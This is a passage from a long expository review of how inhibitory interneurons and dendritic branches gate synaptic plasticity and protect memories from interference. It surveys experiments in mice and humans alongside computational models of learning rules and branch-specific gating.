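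If the VIP cells fire first, they silence the SST cells, and the same signal raises the dendrite's voltage further. Magnesium then leaves the NMDA receptors, other calcium channels open, and calcium enters and sets off the chemical steps that strengthen the synapse. At a neighboring synapse that received no glutamate, the NMDA receptors stay shut even though the dendrite there is just as free of inhibition. Disinhibition therefore makes strengthening possible, and the pattern of input determines which synapses strengthen.

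PV cells mostly control whether the whole neuron fires. In *Interactions between homeostatic plasticity and statistical learning*, Galliano and Keck (2025) propose that dendrite-targeting cells gate learning while PV cells keep overall firing within a healthy range. They call the idea deliberately speculative, and in some experiments PV cells do act as a gate.

One of several signals that can excite VIP cells is acetylcholine, a neuromodulator that neurons deep in the forebrain release across the cortex. Gasselin, Hohl and colleagues (2021), in *Cell-type-specific nicotinic input disinhibits mouse barrel cortex during active sensing*, recorded from single cells in awake mice while drugs blocked fast glutamate signals nearby. When a mouse began to sweep its whiskers, the voltage of VIP cells rose by 2.7 millivolts on average, compared with 0.3 or less in PV, SST and excitatory cells. A drug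 that blocks nicotinic acetylcholine receptors nearly abolished the VIP response. When the researchers used light to make cholinergic fibers release acetylcholine, the voltage of VIP cells rose by 7 millivolts and that of the other types hardly changed. These experiments measured activity, not plasticity, but they show how a chemical that reaches every cell type can still act mainly on one.

### Strengthening synapses in a slice of cortex

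Williams and Holtmaat (2018), in *Higher-order thalamocortical inputs gate synaptic long-term potentiation via disinhibition*, tested the chain one link at a time in slices of mouse barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. They recorded from pyramidal cells in the upper layers while stimulating two inputs together, eight times a second for one minute. An electrode activated fibers from layer 4, which passes on touch signals, and flashes of light activated fibers from the posteromedial thalamus, which probably supplies the cortex with feedback about context. Moving the whiskers of a living mouse at the same rhythm also strengthens synapses.

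The layer 4 synapses strengthened, but the thalamic ones did not. Williams and Holtmaat then repeated the minute of stimulation with different parts of the circuit disabled. They quieted one type of cell by giving it an engineered receptor that responds to a drug.

| Stimulation | What was quiet or blocked | Did layer 4 synapses strengthen? | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 and thalamus | Nothing | Yes | 8 |
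| Layer 4 and thalamus | Thalamic input | No | 6 |
| Layer 4 and thalamus | VIP cells | No | 7 |
| Layer 4 and thalamus | SST cells | Yes | 6 |
| Layer 4 and thalamus | Fast GABA receptors | Yes, in every cell | 10 |
| Layer 4 and thalamus | Fast GABA and NMDA receptors | No | 6 |
| Layer 4 alone | SST cells and thalamic input | No | 7 |

Recordings from the interneurons fit the same account. VIP cells fired on 34% of the paired pulses, compared with 18% when layer 4 acted alone. SST cells fired less on the paired pulses, 7% compared with 20%, though with five cells that drop could be chance.

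The last row of the table is the most informative for a theory of gating. Keeping the SST cells quiet had already disinhibited the dendrites, yet stimulating layer 4 did not strengthen its synapses. Evidently the thalamic input must both excite the VIP cells and add its own excitation to the pyramidal cell to strengthen the synapses. The samples are small, but the same strengthening seems to occur in living animals. When the researchers moved a mouse's whiskers for ten minutes before taking the slice, the pairing had no further effect, presumably because the synapses had already strengthened.

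### Recovering vision in adult mice

If a kitten or a young mouse spends weeks with one eye closed, its visual cortex then responds poorly to that eye. Adult mice recover from this slowly, but they recover faster if they run while watching moving patterns. *A cortical disinhibitory circuit for enhancing adult plasticity* (Fu, Kaneko and colleagues, 2015) tests whether this benefit comes from VIP cells, which running excites, or from the exercise itself.

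Researchers kept one eye of each mouse closed for about five months, reopened it, and had the mice run for four hours a day. In five of the mice, a toxin stopped the VIP cells in visual cortex from releasing their transmitters. After 21 days, the response to the reopened eye, measured from changes in how the cortex reflects light, was 1.40 in these mice and 1.82 in six controls. Both groups ran for about 68% of the time, so a difference in exercise does not explain the gap.

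The next experiment closed one eye of normally reared adult mice for four days, which is too short to change anything in an adult mouse that stays in its cage. With daily running, responses to the open eye rose from 1.41 to 1.69 and responses to the closed eye fell from 2.37 to 1.95. When the toxin had silenced the VIP cells, responses to the open eye did not rise, but responses to the closed eye still fell, from 2.51 to 2.23. Silencing the VIP cells thus blocked the strengthening but did not stop other connections from changing.

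Stimulating VIP cells also increased plasticity without running. Fu and colleagues made these cells sensitive to light in four mice, then stimulated them for four hours a day in the home cage while one eye was closed for five days. The response to the open eye rose by 64% on average. Silencing SST cells instead had a similar effect, as expected if VIP cells work by inhibiting SST cells. The toxin blocks the release of both GABA and the peptide VIP cells are named for, so experiments using it can't show which one matters. *Stimulus-specific enhancement in mouse visual cortex requires GABA but not VIP-peptide release* (2024) found that a related kind of visual plasticity depends on GABA.

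### Learning from a shock

In fear conditioning, a mouse hears a tone and then receives a mild foot shock. Afterward it freezes when it hears the tone. The procedure is useful for studying plasticity gates because the learning happens at a known moment.

Letzkus, Wolff and colleagues (2011), in *A disinhibitory microcircuit for associative fear learning in the auditory cortex*, traced the effect of the shock in the auditory cortex. The shock releases acetylcholine, which excites interneurons in layer 1, the outermost layer. These inhibit PV cells in the layers just below, which releases the pyramidal cells there from inhibition. When the researchers blocked this disinhibition with drugs or light, the mice failed to learn. Möhler and Rudolph (2017), in *Disinhibition, an emerging pharmacology of learning and memory*, describe the layer 1 cells as VIP cells that also inhibit SST cells, which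 would make the circuit more like the one in barrel cortex than the 2011 paper's summary suggests. It is also unclear how generally fear learning depends on the auditory cortex. According to *Fear Learning Regulates Cortical Sensory Representations by Suppressing Habituation* (2018), researchers disagree about whether the auditory cortex is involved because the sounds are complex or because the animal has to tell two sounds apart.

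Krabbe, Paradiso and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive disinhibitory gating by VIP interneurons permits associative learning*, studied the basolateral amygdala, a structure beneath the cortex that is essential for fear learning. They imaged the cells in freely moving mice with miniature microscopes. The shock activated 76% of 170 VIP cells and inhibited 34% of 152 SST cells. Recordings in slices then showed the wiring behind these responses. Activating the VIP cells with light inhibited every SST cell they recorded and 92% of the PV cells, but only 49% of the excitatory projection neurons, and those weakly.

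To test whether the VIP response matters, the researchers paired a tone with a shock once and used light to suppress the response during the shock. The mice reacted to the shock as usual but froze much less to the tone the next day. When the researchers later paired a different tone with a shock without suppressing the VIP cells, the same mice learned normally.

The VIP cells' response to the shock also depended on what the mouse expected. It shrank over repeated pairings as the mouse learned that the tone predicted the shock. It had not recovered the next day, which suggests that the cells had not merely tired, and they now responded more to the tone. The signal that opens this gate is therefore close to surprise. The preprint called it "instructive", while the version that Krabbe and colleagues published in 2019 calls it "mandatory". "Mandatory" fits the evidence better, because the experiments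 show that learning needs the signal but not that the signal specifies what to learn.

Not all circuits follow this pattern. *Amygdala interneuron subtypes control fear learning through disinhibition* (Wolff et al., 2014) reports that the tone excites PV cells, which inhibit SST cells and so disinhibit the dendrites. *Prefrontal Disinhibition in Social Fear* describes experiments by Cummings and Clem in the prefrontal cortex in which SST cells cause disinhibition by inhibiting PV cells. *Inhibition of Pyramidal Neurons in the Basal Amygdala Promotes Fear Learning* (2018) reports that inhibiting pyramidal cells impairs learning in the lateral amygdala but helps it in the neighboring basal amygdala. To predict whether a cell's firing opens or closes the gate, one therefore has to know what it connects to in that region as well as its type.

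### When inhibition decides the direction of change

In several models, the amount of inhibition determines whether a synapse strengthens or weakens, so a closed gate may do more than prevent strengthening.

Miehl and Gjorgjieva (2022), in *Stability and learning in excitatory synapses by nonlinear inhibitory plasticity*, use a rule in which an excitatory weight changes in proportion to

$$\rho\,\nu\,(\nu - c)$$

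where $\rho$ is the firing rate of the sending cell, $\nu$ that of the receiving cell, and $c$ a threshold, here 1. Take a receiving cell with an excitatory drive of 3 and $\rho = 1$, and let its firing rate be the excitation minus the inhibition. If the inhibition is 1.5, the cell fires at 1.5 and the weight grows, at a rate of 0.75. If the inhibition is 2.5, the cell fires at 0.5 and the weight shrinks, at a rate of −0.25. If the inhibition is 3, the cell is silent and nothing changes. Moderate inhibition thus erodes the synapse, and only full silence protects it.

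In this model inhibition affects plasticity only through the firing rate. Rossbroich and Zenke (2023), in *Dis-inhibitory neuronal circuits can control the sign of synaptic plasticity*, propose that it also has a direct effect. They were looking for a way neurons could learn from errors using only signals available at their own synapses. In their network, every excitatory cell excites an inhibitory partner, which inhibits it in return. Feedback about the network's error goes only to the partner. If the excitatory cell should have been more active, the feedback reduces the partner's activity.

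Once the activity settles, the partner's voltage equals the excitatory cell's firing rate minus the error signal. The excitatory cell could work out the error from its own rate and that voltage, but it has no access to the voltage. What it does receive is the partner's inhibition, $r_I$, and Rossbroich and Zenke assume that it can estimate the voltage as a straight-line function of this, $\theta + \delta r_I$. The learning rule becomes

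$$\Delta w \propto (r_E - \theta - \delta\, r_I)\;\phi'(u)\; r_{\text{pre}}$$

where $r_E$ is the cell's own firing rate, $r_{\text{pre}}$ that of the sending cell, and $\phi'(u)$ measures how readily the cell's firing responds to a change in its voltage. The term in brackets sets the direction. With $r_E = 5$, $\theta = 1$ and $\delta = 1$, an inhibition of 2 makes it +2 and the synapse strengthens. An inhibition of 6 makes it −2 and the synapse weakens, although the cell is firing at the same rate.

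On a standard set of handwritten digits, a network with three hidden layers reached 96.5% accuracy with this rule, compared with 98.3% for ordinary backpropagation. On a harder set of clothing pictures, it reached 86.8%, compared with 89.4%. Its accuracy fell to 96.0% and 84.6% when the feedback connections changed slowly, as real synapses would, instead of adjusting to every picture. The model also requires one inhibitory cell for each excitatory cell, whereas real circuits have fewer inhibitory cells and each contacts many neighbors.

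Some experimental evidence supports the general idea that inhibition affects whether synapses strengthen or weaken. Möhler and Rudolph describe mice that lack one kind of GABA receptor, which supplies a steady background inhibition to the dendrites of hippocampal pyramidal cells. Slow electrical stimulation weakened synapses in slices from normal mice but strengthened them in slices from these mice.

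This result is awkward for continual learning, because a gate that preserves an old memory should leave that memory's synapses unchanged. Under both rules, an active synapse stays fixed only if the inhibition has just the right strength to cancel the change. The reliable way to protect the synapse is to silence it or the cell, which is activity gating.

### A gate on plasticity, or on activity?

A true plasticity gate would control how readily a synapse changes without affecting the signal it transmits. Disinhibition makes pyramidal cells respond more strongly, and stronger responses could increase learning without any separate gate.

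The slice experiments come closest to separating the two. The pyramidal cells did not fire during the minute of paired stimulation, so the strengthening cannot have come from extra spikes traveling back into the dendrites or around the network. Quieting the VIP cells, which closes the gate, also removed the extra voltage that arises when the two inputs coincide, while leaving the touch signal from layer 4 close to its normal size. A single pulse evoked about 1.1 millivolts in those slices and 1.4 in slices with working VIP cells, a difference well within chance, but the first paired pulse evoked 1.0 millivolt instead of 2.4.

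In practice, this acts as a gate on plasticity, although it still works through the dendrite's voltage. Across all their recordings, Williams and Holtmaat found that synapses strengthened more when the first response during the stimulation was larger relative to the response beforehand (a correlation of 0.56).

Fu and colleagues controlled for the effect of firing in the visual cortex by using light to stimulate mostly pyramidal cells instead of VIP cells. Responses to the two eyes did not change, so extra firing alone apparently does not open the gate to plasticity. But the test involved only three mice, and bursts of firing unrelated to what the animal sees are a poor imitation of a stronger visual response. Activating VIP cells does strengthen visual responses, and this experiment does not separate that effect from their effect on plasticity.

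The fear experiments do not separate them either. When Krabbe and colleagues suppressed the VIP cells, the projection neurons responded less to the shock, and fewer of them came to respond to the tone. The weaker response to the shock may fully explain why the mice learned less.

Rossbroich and Zenke suggest the cleaner test of injecting inhibitory current into a neuron while holding its activity constant, to see whether the threshold between synaptic weakening and strengthening moves. Their model predicts that it will, whereas the rule that Miehl and Gjorgjieva use predicts that it will not, because inhibition in that rule affects plasticity only through the firing rate.

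### How narrowly the gate can open

A gate that prevents forgetting has to be selective, but the signals that drive VIP cells are mostly broad. *Cortex-wide response mode of VIP-expressing inhibitory neurons by reward and punishment* (2022) reports that rewards and punishments activate these cells across the cortex. A single neuron in the posteromedial thalamus sends fibers over a large part of the barrel cortex, and Williams and Holtmaat suggest that its activity could enable learning throughout that region. However, *Heterogeneous plasticity of amygdala interneurons in associative learning and extinction* (2025) found that responses varied within both the VIP and SST populations as mice learned to fear a tone and then learned that it was safe. Some subgroups might therefore have narrower targets, but these experiments did not activate one subgroup at a time.

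Which synapses change seems to depend mostly on their inputs. The light that Fu and colleagues shone on VIP cells carried no information about either eye, yet only responses to the open eye grew. In the slices, the layer 4 synapses strengthened, while the thalamic synapses on the same cells did not change.

Miehl and Gjorgjieva show in simulation that a signal affecting all of a cell's inputs equally can still make the cell prefer a few of them. Their model cell has ten inputs, each with its own matching group of inhibitory cells, plus one general inhibitory group. The inhibitory synapses also learn, strengthening whenever the cell fires above its threshold. Turning down the general group did not make the cell prefer any input, because the matching inhibition quickly grew to cancel whatever the active input had gained. Turning down all ten matching groups equally did make the cell selective.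 Competition between the inputs left a few of them strong, and the random order in which the inputs appeared helped to decide which.

This kind of selectivity protects synapses that are silent while the gate is open, but not those that belong to an old memory and are also active during the new experience, which is where interference arises. In the two-task example from the previous section, the first input is active in both tasks, so a gate that relies on activity would leave its weight free to change. A disinhibitory signal that covers a whole region mainly controls when learning happens. It can prevent synapses from changing during uneventful hours, but another mechanism is needed to keep two important experiences from interfering with each other. SST cells may supply one by inhibiting some dendritic branches more than others, as the next section discusses.

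### Inhibition and memory in people

Researchers cannot record from identified interneurons in healthy people, so they rely on indirect measures. *Neural inhibition for continual learning and memory* (Barron, 2021) reviews this work. The main tool is magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which uses a brain scanner to estimate the concentration of GABA in a block of tissue, typically a cube about two centimeters wide.

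When people learn a sequence of hand movements, GABA falls quickly in the sensorimotor cortex opposite the moving hand, but not when they use the same force in a task with nothing to learn. Lorazepam, which strengthens the effect of GABA, slows motor learning. A weak electric current through the scalp lowers GABA and improves motor learning, and the people whose GABA drops most tend to learn best. In the visual cortex, however, GABA falls as people learn to detect a target but rises as they learn to tell fine features apart.

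Barron also describes an experiment by Koolschijn and colleagues on interference between memories. Over two days, participants learned two overlapping sets of associations, each tied to its own context. On the third day, the researchers used the electric current to lower GABA in part of the neocortex. The patterns of brain activity for the two memories then interfered with each other more. Participants who lost more GABA showed more interference, and the amount of interference predicted how much they confused the two contexts.

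This is good evidence that inhibition helps keep overlapping memories separate during recall. Both memories had already formed when the current was switched on, so the experiment does not show that inhibition protected the first set of synapses while the second was forming. The effect resembles activity gating, where the right gate has to close again at every recall. Möhler and Rudolph likewise report that mice need disinhibition in the prefrontal cortex to express a fear memory, as well as disinhibition elsewhere to acquire one.

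Another study in Barron's review describes something closer to a plasticity gate. People who kept practicing a visual task well past mastery were protected from interference by later learning, and the chemical balance in their visual cortex shifted from glutamate toward GABA. Barron suggests that inhibition usually catches up with new learning over some hours. Until it does, a memory is easier to disturb and easier to generalize from. If that is right, the brain would favor transfer soon after learning and retention later.

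These measurements provide only indirect evidence about the circuit studied in slices. Spectroscopy measures all the GABA in the tissue, only part of which is involved in signaling between neurons. It is also too slow to follow events at synapses, and it cannot distinguish SST cells from PV or VIP cells. The electric current changes the general excitability of the cortex as well as GABA. A fall in GABA during learning would be expected if VIP cells were opening a gate, but other changes could also cause it.

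Experiments in mice can show more specifically where the inhibition acts. Möhler and Rudolph describe mice in which researchers reduced the same background GABA receptor only in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. The mice learned the first location of a hidden platform in a water maze as well as normal mice, and remembered a tone they had learned to fear. They did worse when the platform moved and when they had to tell a dangerous box from a similar safe one. The receptors were scarce throughout learning and testing, so these experiments do not show at which stage the missing inhibition mattered.

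## Dendritic branches: confining change to part of a neuron

To keep two experiences from interfering with each other, inhibition would have to let some of a cell's synapses change while preventing change in the rest. The dendritic branch is a natural unit for this control. A pyramidal cell has a few dozen branches and thousands of synapses. If each branch can learn separately, a cell can help store a new memory on one branch while the synapses that serve an old memory on another branch stay unchanged.

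### How a branch produces its own spike

A thin branch does more than add up its inputs. When enough neighboring synapses are active together, the first NMDA receptors to open raise the voltage, which unblocks more receptors and raises the voltage further, until the branch produces a large, prolonged voltage called an NMDA spike. In *Local processors*, a review of dendritic computation, Hu, Glatz and Palmer (2026) say this spike extends about 30 micrometers along the branch and lasts 50 to 100 milliseconds. Dendrites also produce brief, local sodium spikes. Their calcium spikes start in the upper part of the tree, can spread widely, and can make the cell body fire a burst.

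The calcium that enters during these events can strengthen the active synapses, so the way an experience distributes its inputs across branches affects which synapses change. Suppose a branch needs 15 active synapses to produce a spike, and an experience activates 30 of a cell's synapses. If 20 of them share a branch, that branch produces a spike and its active synapses can strengthen. If the 30 are scattered over 30 branches, no branch produces a spike, and none of the synapses strengthen through this mechanism.

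The fluorescent indicators used in living animals show calcium, not voltage. An event reported as a calcium spike may therefore have begun as an NMDA spike, or as a burst from the cell body that traveled into only some branches.

### Running forward and running backward

In *Branch-specific dendritic Ca2+ spikes cause persistent synaptic plasticity* (2015), Joseph Cichon and Wen-Biao Gan of New York University looked for branch-specific learning in mice. While the mice learned to run forward and to run backward on a treadmill, Cichon and Gan used a microscope to record calcium in the apical tufts of layer 5 pyramidal cells in the motor cortex. These cells have their bodies deep in the cortex, and each sends a tuft of thin branches up to the surface.

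Both tasks produced calcium spikes in the tufts of individual cells, but on different branches. Most excitatory synapses sit on spines, tiny knobs on the dendrite. A calcium spike strengthened the spines that were active on its branch at that moment, and they stayed stronger.

Cichon and Gan then inactivated the SST cells, which normally inhibit these branches. Forward and backward running now often produced calcium spikes on the same branches, and learning the second task partly undid what the mice had learned in the first. A spine that had strengthened during one task weakened if it was active some seconds before a calcium spike that the other task produced. Learning the second task also disrupted the increase in pyramidal cell activity and the improvement in running that had followed the first.

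These results suggest how learning one task can damage another when both use the same branch. A spine strengthened during forward running may still receive some input during backward running, at moments unrelated to the new task's calcium spikes. This input does no harm if the branch stays quiet, but the spine weakens if the branch produces a calcium spike a few seconds later.

This is the most direct evidence from animals that losing a gate causes interference, because the researchers removed a candidate gate and saw harm to both synapses and behavior. The harm also appeared at single spines, which a general disturbance of the cortex would not obviously explain.

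The weak point in this evidence is the link between shared branches and forgetting. Inactivating the SST cells made the tasks share branches, but it also removed inhibition from all the tufts at once and, because SST cells inhibit PV cells, probably changed the inhibition around the cell bodies. The overlap and the forgetting could therefore be separate effects of the same manipulation. A decisive experiment would make two tasks use the same branch without changing the rest of the circuit, but researchers have not found a way to do this during motor learning.

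Interfering with SST cells can also impair the learning of a single skill. *Subtype-specific plasticity of inhibitory circuits in motor cortex during motor learning* (2015) reports that using light to suppress these cells while mice practiced a movement made spines abnormally stable, that stimulating the cells made spines unstable, and that both impaired learning. The abnormal stability need not contradict Cichon and Gan's results, because the two studies measured different things, and a spine can survive and still grow weaker. A more serious worry is that mice without working SST cells may be poor learners in general. The timing is evidence against that being the whole explanation, because the loss in Cichon and Gan's mice came when they learned the other task.

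According to the university's announcement, which appears in Neuroscience News' *Tracking Dendritic Activity During Learning Reveals How the Brain Encodes and Stores Information*, the animals lost what they had just learned. The paper's abstract uses only the weaker word "disrupted".

### How independent are branches in a working brain?

Other imaging studies have found that branches are much less independent. According to *The dendritic engram*, a review of how dendrites store memories, most calcium imaging during behavior shows dendrites and cell bodies active together. Kerlin, Mohar and colleagues (2019), in *Functional clustering of dendritic activity during decision-making*, point out that Cichon and Gan recorded only short stretches of dendrite, which makes it hard to tell whether an event occurred in one branch or in the whole cell.

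Kerlin and colleagues built a microscope that could record a cell body (or, in layer 5 cells, the trunk below the tuft) along with up to 300 micrometers of connected dendrite. Their mice felt a pole with their whiskers, waited two seconds, and then licked to the left or right depending on where the pole had been. Most calcium events appeared throughout the recorded parts of a cell at once. After correcting for false alarms, they found that only about 4% of the activity in the dendrites of upper-layer cells was independent of the cell body, compared with 15% in layer 5 tufts, which they measured in five cells from four mice. Some of the independent activity came from one branch staying bright after an event that had begun across the whole cell.

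These numbers weaken the idea that branches learn entirely alone, but they don't refute Cichon and Gan, who worked in layer 5 tufts, the more independent of the two kinds. A branch can also learn separately without acting alone. If a spike from the cell body reaches all the branches and one of them admits more calcium because its own synapses are active, only that branch may cross the threshold for strengthening. Kerlin and colleagues note that their method would count such an event as global. After they subtracted the part of the signal that came from the cell body, the remaining task-related activity differed between branches and clustered over stretches of about 10 micrometers.

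Finding changes on separate branches also does not prove that inhibition separated them. In *Emergence of Stable Synaptic Clusters on Dendrites Through Synaptic Rewiring*, a simulated neuron forms and loses synapses according to simple rules, driven by dendritic spikes, and ends up with different groups of inputs on different branches. Those clusters survive when the neuron learns new patterns. If forward and backward running use different input cells, some separation might arise this way, and SST cells might be needed only to keep the branches from all responding together.

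### Choosing branches with dense wiring

Gating single branches seems to require precise wiring. *A dendritic disinhibitory circuit mechanism for pathway-specific gating*, by Guangyu Robert Yang, John Murray and Xiao-Jing Wang, showed that an SST cell can target only a few branches on each pyramidal cell, even though it contacts more than 60% of the pyramidal cells near it. This dense contact between cells had led some researchers to describe cortical inhibition as a blanket.

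The argument takes a few lines of arithmetic. Let $p$ be the chance that an SST cell contacts a particular branch, and let a pyramidal cell have $N$ branches. The SST cell misses the whole neuron only if it misses every branch, so the chance that it contacts the neuron somewhere is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

With $P = 0.6$ and $N = 30$, $p$ is about 0.03. A typical SST cell therefore reaches only one or two branches of each neuron it contacts. The simulated patch of cortex has about 160 SST cells, so roughly five of them (160 × 0.03) inhibit each branch.

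With as few as five SST cells contacting each branch, silencing SST cells at random can select some branches over others. Suppose exactly five SST cells contact each branch and a context signal silences a random half of all SST cells. About 19% of branches will then have at most one active SST cell left, and another 19% will have at least four. Another context silences a different half and frees a different set of branches from inhibition. If fifty SST cells contacted each branch, almost every branch would keep between a third and two-thirds of its inhibition, so inhibition would differ little from branch to branch.

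Yang and colleagues measure the result by comparing a neuron's response to an input when the gate is open, $r_{\text{on}}$, with its response when the gate is closed, $r_{\text{off}}$:

$$\text{gating selectivity} = \frac{r_{\text{on}} - r_{\text{off}}}{r_{\text{on}} + r_{\text{off}}}$$

Random wiring gave a selectivity of about 0.5, so the open gate let through three times as much as the closed one. Adding PV cells improved selectivity. Silencing SST cells releases the PV cells they inhibit, which increases the inhibition around the cell body by about the same amount everywhere. If the responses with the gate open and closed are 3 and 1, and the extra inhibition subtracts 0.5 from each, selectivity rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

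The model also places requirements on the signal that chooses the target. If the signal goes only to VIP cells, it has to pick out a small subset of them, and those cells have to contact only some of the SST cells. The requirement is looser if the signal excites both VIP and SST cells, because the VIP cells can then inhibit all the SST cells about equally while direct excitation keeps a chosen group of SST cells firing. In both cases the SST cells should behave differently in different contexts, but the evidence for this is mixed. Recordings in the mouse motor cortex found SST cells that were strongly selective for forward or backward movement, which fits Cichon and Gan's tasks well. Recordings in the prefrontal cortex of mice telling sounds apart found that SST cells all responded in much the same way.

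For the gate to work, each input must also connect to the branches that its context opens. The researchers found that learning can produce this arrangement. They spread the synapses of several input pathways evenly over a neuron's branches, then activated one pathway at a time, releasing a different set of branches from inhibition for each. Active synapses strengthened on the released branches and weakened on the inhibited ones, while silent synapses did not change. Each pathway became concentrated on the branches released for it, with a selectivity of about 0.7.

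This weakening is a problem for continual learning whenever a new task uses some of an old memory's inputs. Yang, Murray and Wang wanted to explain how a brain area can respond to one source and ignore another, not how to prevent forgetting. To select between sources, a closed gate should block the signal, and it does no harm if the synapse also weakens. They tested the circuit by fitting it to the choices of a monkey that judged either the color or the motion of moving dots, depending on a cue.

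### Overlapping assemblies on separate branches

Sebastian Onasch, Christoph Miehl, Maurycy Miękus and Julijana Gjorgjieva applied branch gating directly to forgetting in *Assembly-based computations through contextual dendritic gating of plasticity*, posted as a preprint in 2025 and published in *Neuron* in 2026. They studied neuronal assemblies, which are groups of strongly connected neurons that become active together. Activating some members of an assembly can activate the rest through these strong connections, so a fragment of a memory can be enough to recall the whole. When two assemblies share neurons, forming the second may break up the first if every synapse on the shared neurons can change.

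In the model, each excitatory neuron has a cell body that fires spikes and several branches that respond nonlinearly. Whether a synapse changes depends on the voltage of its own branch. Miehl (2025) explains that the balance between excitation and inhibition on a branch determines whether its synapses strengthen or weaken, and by how much. Context-dependent inhibition therefore controls which branches can learn.

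Inhibiting individual branches can let a neuron join assembly A and later assembly B without changing the connections that tie it to A. In the first context, inhibition is lifted from branch 1. The other members of A are active, so their synapses on branch 1 strengthen, and the neuron now responds when they fire. In the second context, inhibition returns to branch 1 and is lifted from branch 2, where the members of B form their own strong synapses. If the gate acted on whole neurons, as in the random gating that Hiratani studied, the network would have to silence the neuron in one of the two contexts to get the same protection.

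The simulated assemblies could overlap without erasing one another, and partial input reliably recalled them. SyNergy's *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026), a summary from the Munich research cluster to which Gjorgjieva belongs, describes two further operations. In projection, an assembly in one brain area gives rise to a matching assembly in another. In association, assemblies from different areas become linked. The researchers combined these operations in a task with pictures and sounds, in which some of the pictures were ambiguous. For example, the same blurred shape might be a dog or a fox, and only a bark or a yelp could show which it was. The network formed separate assemblies for the two cases in an area that received both kinds of input, so it distinguished pictures that vision alone could not.

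How much of this would apply to a brain depends on the inhibition. In the model, inhibition already reflects the context and falls on particular branches. In an animal, some other circuit would have to identify the current context and signal it to the right SST cells. Cichon and Gan showed that calcium spikes can be specific to a branch, but nobody has yet shown that the inhibition is. Recording inhibitory currents from single branches in a living animal would show whether it is, but Yang and colleagues consider this technically difficult.

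The inhibition also has to protect a branch almost perfectly. If each later task weakened a shielded synapse by only 2%, fifty tasks would leave it with 36% of its strength. The random wiring described above leaks far more than 2% of the signal, though a signal leak does not translate directly into a loss of strength.

A neuron also has a limited supply of branches. If each context opened a random tenth of them, then after ten further contexts about 65% of the branches that held an early memory would have opened again at least once. Reopening does harm only if the old synapses are active at the time, so the real capacity is larger than this suggests, but it is not unlimited. A circuit could do better by choosing unused branches, which would require a signal about where earlier memories lie. (Some artificial networks give their units dendrites that respond to context, and face the same limit.)

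### Learning without runaway activity

Dendritic branches may also help keep a network's activity stable. When a synapse strengthens because the cells on both sides are active, the receiving cell fires more, which strengthens the synapse further. In a network whose cells excite one another, this loop can drive activity out of control. Gates that slow learning everywhere keep activity stable but also limit how much the network learns.

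*Dendrites help mitigate the plasticity-stability dilemma*, by Katharina Wilmes and Claudia Clopath, compares gating plasticity at dendritic synapses with gating it at synapses near the cell body, using simulated networks of spiking neurons. The dendritic synapses could change more before the network became unstable. The strength of coupling between the dendrite and the cell body was critical, and restricting plasticity to part of the dendrites improved stability further.

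A synapse on a distant dendritic branch can change more than one next to the cell body because it has less influence on whether the cell fires. Suppose a network can tolerate an increase of 0.3 in the total drive to its cell bodies. A synapse next to the cell body passes on its full strength, so its weight can grow by 0.3. If a synapse on a distant branch passes on only three-tenths of its strength, its weight can grow by 1. The cell can therefore store a larger change on the branch, but with a smaller immediate effect on its output. A change that barely affects the cell's firing is of little use until something opens the branch or strengthens its link to the cell body.

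Wilmes and Clopath use stability to mean steady firing rates. A network can keep its firing rates steady and still overwrite an old memory, so their result supports dendritic gating but does not show that it prevents forgetting. It also suggests why a brain might place its most plastic synapses on distant branches.

### Gating the branch at recall

Branches might also protect memories by controlling which ones an animal can recall. *Dendritic excitatory-inhibitory balance and branch-specific gating enable selective recall of associative memories* (2026) describes a spiking model that stores several sets of memories across the same dendritic trees. Inhibiting selected branches determines which set is available, so a partial cue does not retrieve a mixture of conflicting memories. This mechanism gates activity at the scale of a branch and does not require the synapses there to be plastic.

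The model itself generates the signal that chooses the branches. Candidate sets compete in a readout circuit, and the activity of the circuit's interneurons then indicates which set is in use. The model therefore needs no outside context signal, provided that the cue contains enough information to pick a winner. Both models predict that interneurons carry information about context, so finding such cells would not show whether they control learning or recall. Experimenters could test this by disturbing the interneurons only while an animal learns, or only while it remembers.

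### One core of cells, two patterns of firing

Another explanation does not rely on separate branches. In 2026 Joaquin Gonzalez, Mihály Vöröslakos and colleagues at New York University published recordings from six mice, using up to 1,024 channels at once. They followed signals from CA3, an area of the hippocampus that sends out fast-changing information, to its neighbor CA1, and on to the retrosplenial cortex, which is important for navigation. About a quarter of the CA1 memory cells formed a shared core that handled both incoming and outgoing signals. Neuroscience News' *Hippocampal CA1 Hub Safeguards Past Knowledge* calls this core a "memory switchboard".

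The researchers looked for combinations of cells in one area whose joint activity tracked the joint activity of another area, after removing whatever a third area could explain. The combinations that linked CA1 to CA3 differed from those that linked CA1 to the retrosplenial cortex, although they drew on many of the same cells. For example, suppose that input from CA3 makes two cells more active, and that the cortex responds only to the difference between them. If the activity of both cells rises by 2, the difference does not change, so the cortex does not respond. The same two cells can therefore carry one signal in their sum and another in their difference.

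Tasks that activate the same cells in patterns at right angles do not interfere, as the algebra of a learning step showed. A brain that arranged its activity this way could keep memories apart without blocking plasticity at any synapse. It would also avoid the limit on branches, though each new pattern would still use up one of the available directions.

The recordings showed that the mice kept signals coming into CA1 separate from signals going out, but they don't establish that memories are kept separate from each other in the same way. The mice ran back and forth on a track with water at each end, and the recordings also covered a nonspatial task, but the researchers did not teach the mice one thing, then something that conflicted with it, and then test the first. During sleep after the experience, reactivation of the CA1–CA3 patterns correlated with the hippocampus's replay of the day's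 activity, while reactivation of the CA1–cortex patterns did not. This fits the researchers' suggestion that the hippocampus can keep changing while its map in the cortex stays stable, but the claim that older memories survive because of this is an interpretation.

The recordings also do not rule out branch gating. They measured the spikes of whole cells, and a cell might take part in different patterns because different branches drive it. The recordings do show that finding the same cells active in two situations is not evidence that the two will interfere.

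### Sharing a branch on purpose

An animal sometimes benefits from connecting memories rather than keeping them separate. If a mouse explores two places within a short time and then has a bad experience in one of them, it can be useful to treat the other with caution as well. Neuroscientists call this memory linking. An abstract in World Wide's *dendritic compartments*, a listing of neuroscience talks, describes experiments on linking in the mouse retrosplenial cortex. Memories formed close together in time tended to share neurons, and linked memories, unlike independent ones, also used the same stretches of dendrite. The researchers describe the dendrites' role in linking as causal.

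This need not contradict Cichon and Gan, in whose mice a shared branch led to loss, because two memories can share a branch without sharing synapses. Each can have its own spines there, and activity in one group can make it easier for the other to trigger a spike without weakening either. In the motor cortex of Cichon and Gan's mice, the spines that weakened were those active seconds before a spike that belonged to the other task. Whether two memories on one branch help or harm each other may therefore depend on the timing of their inputs.

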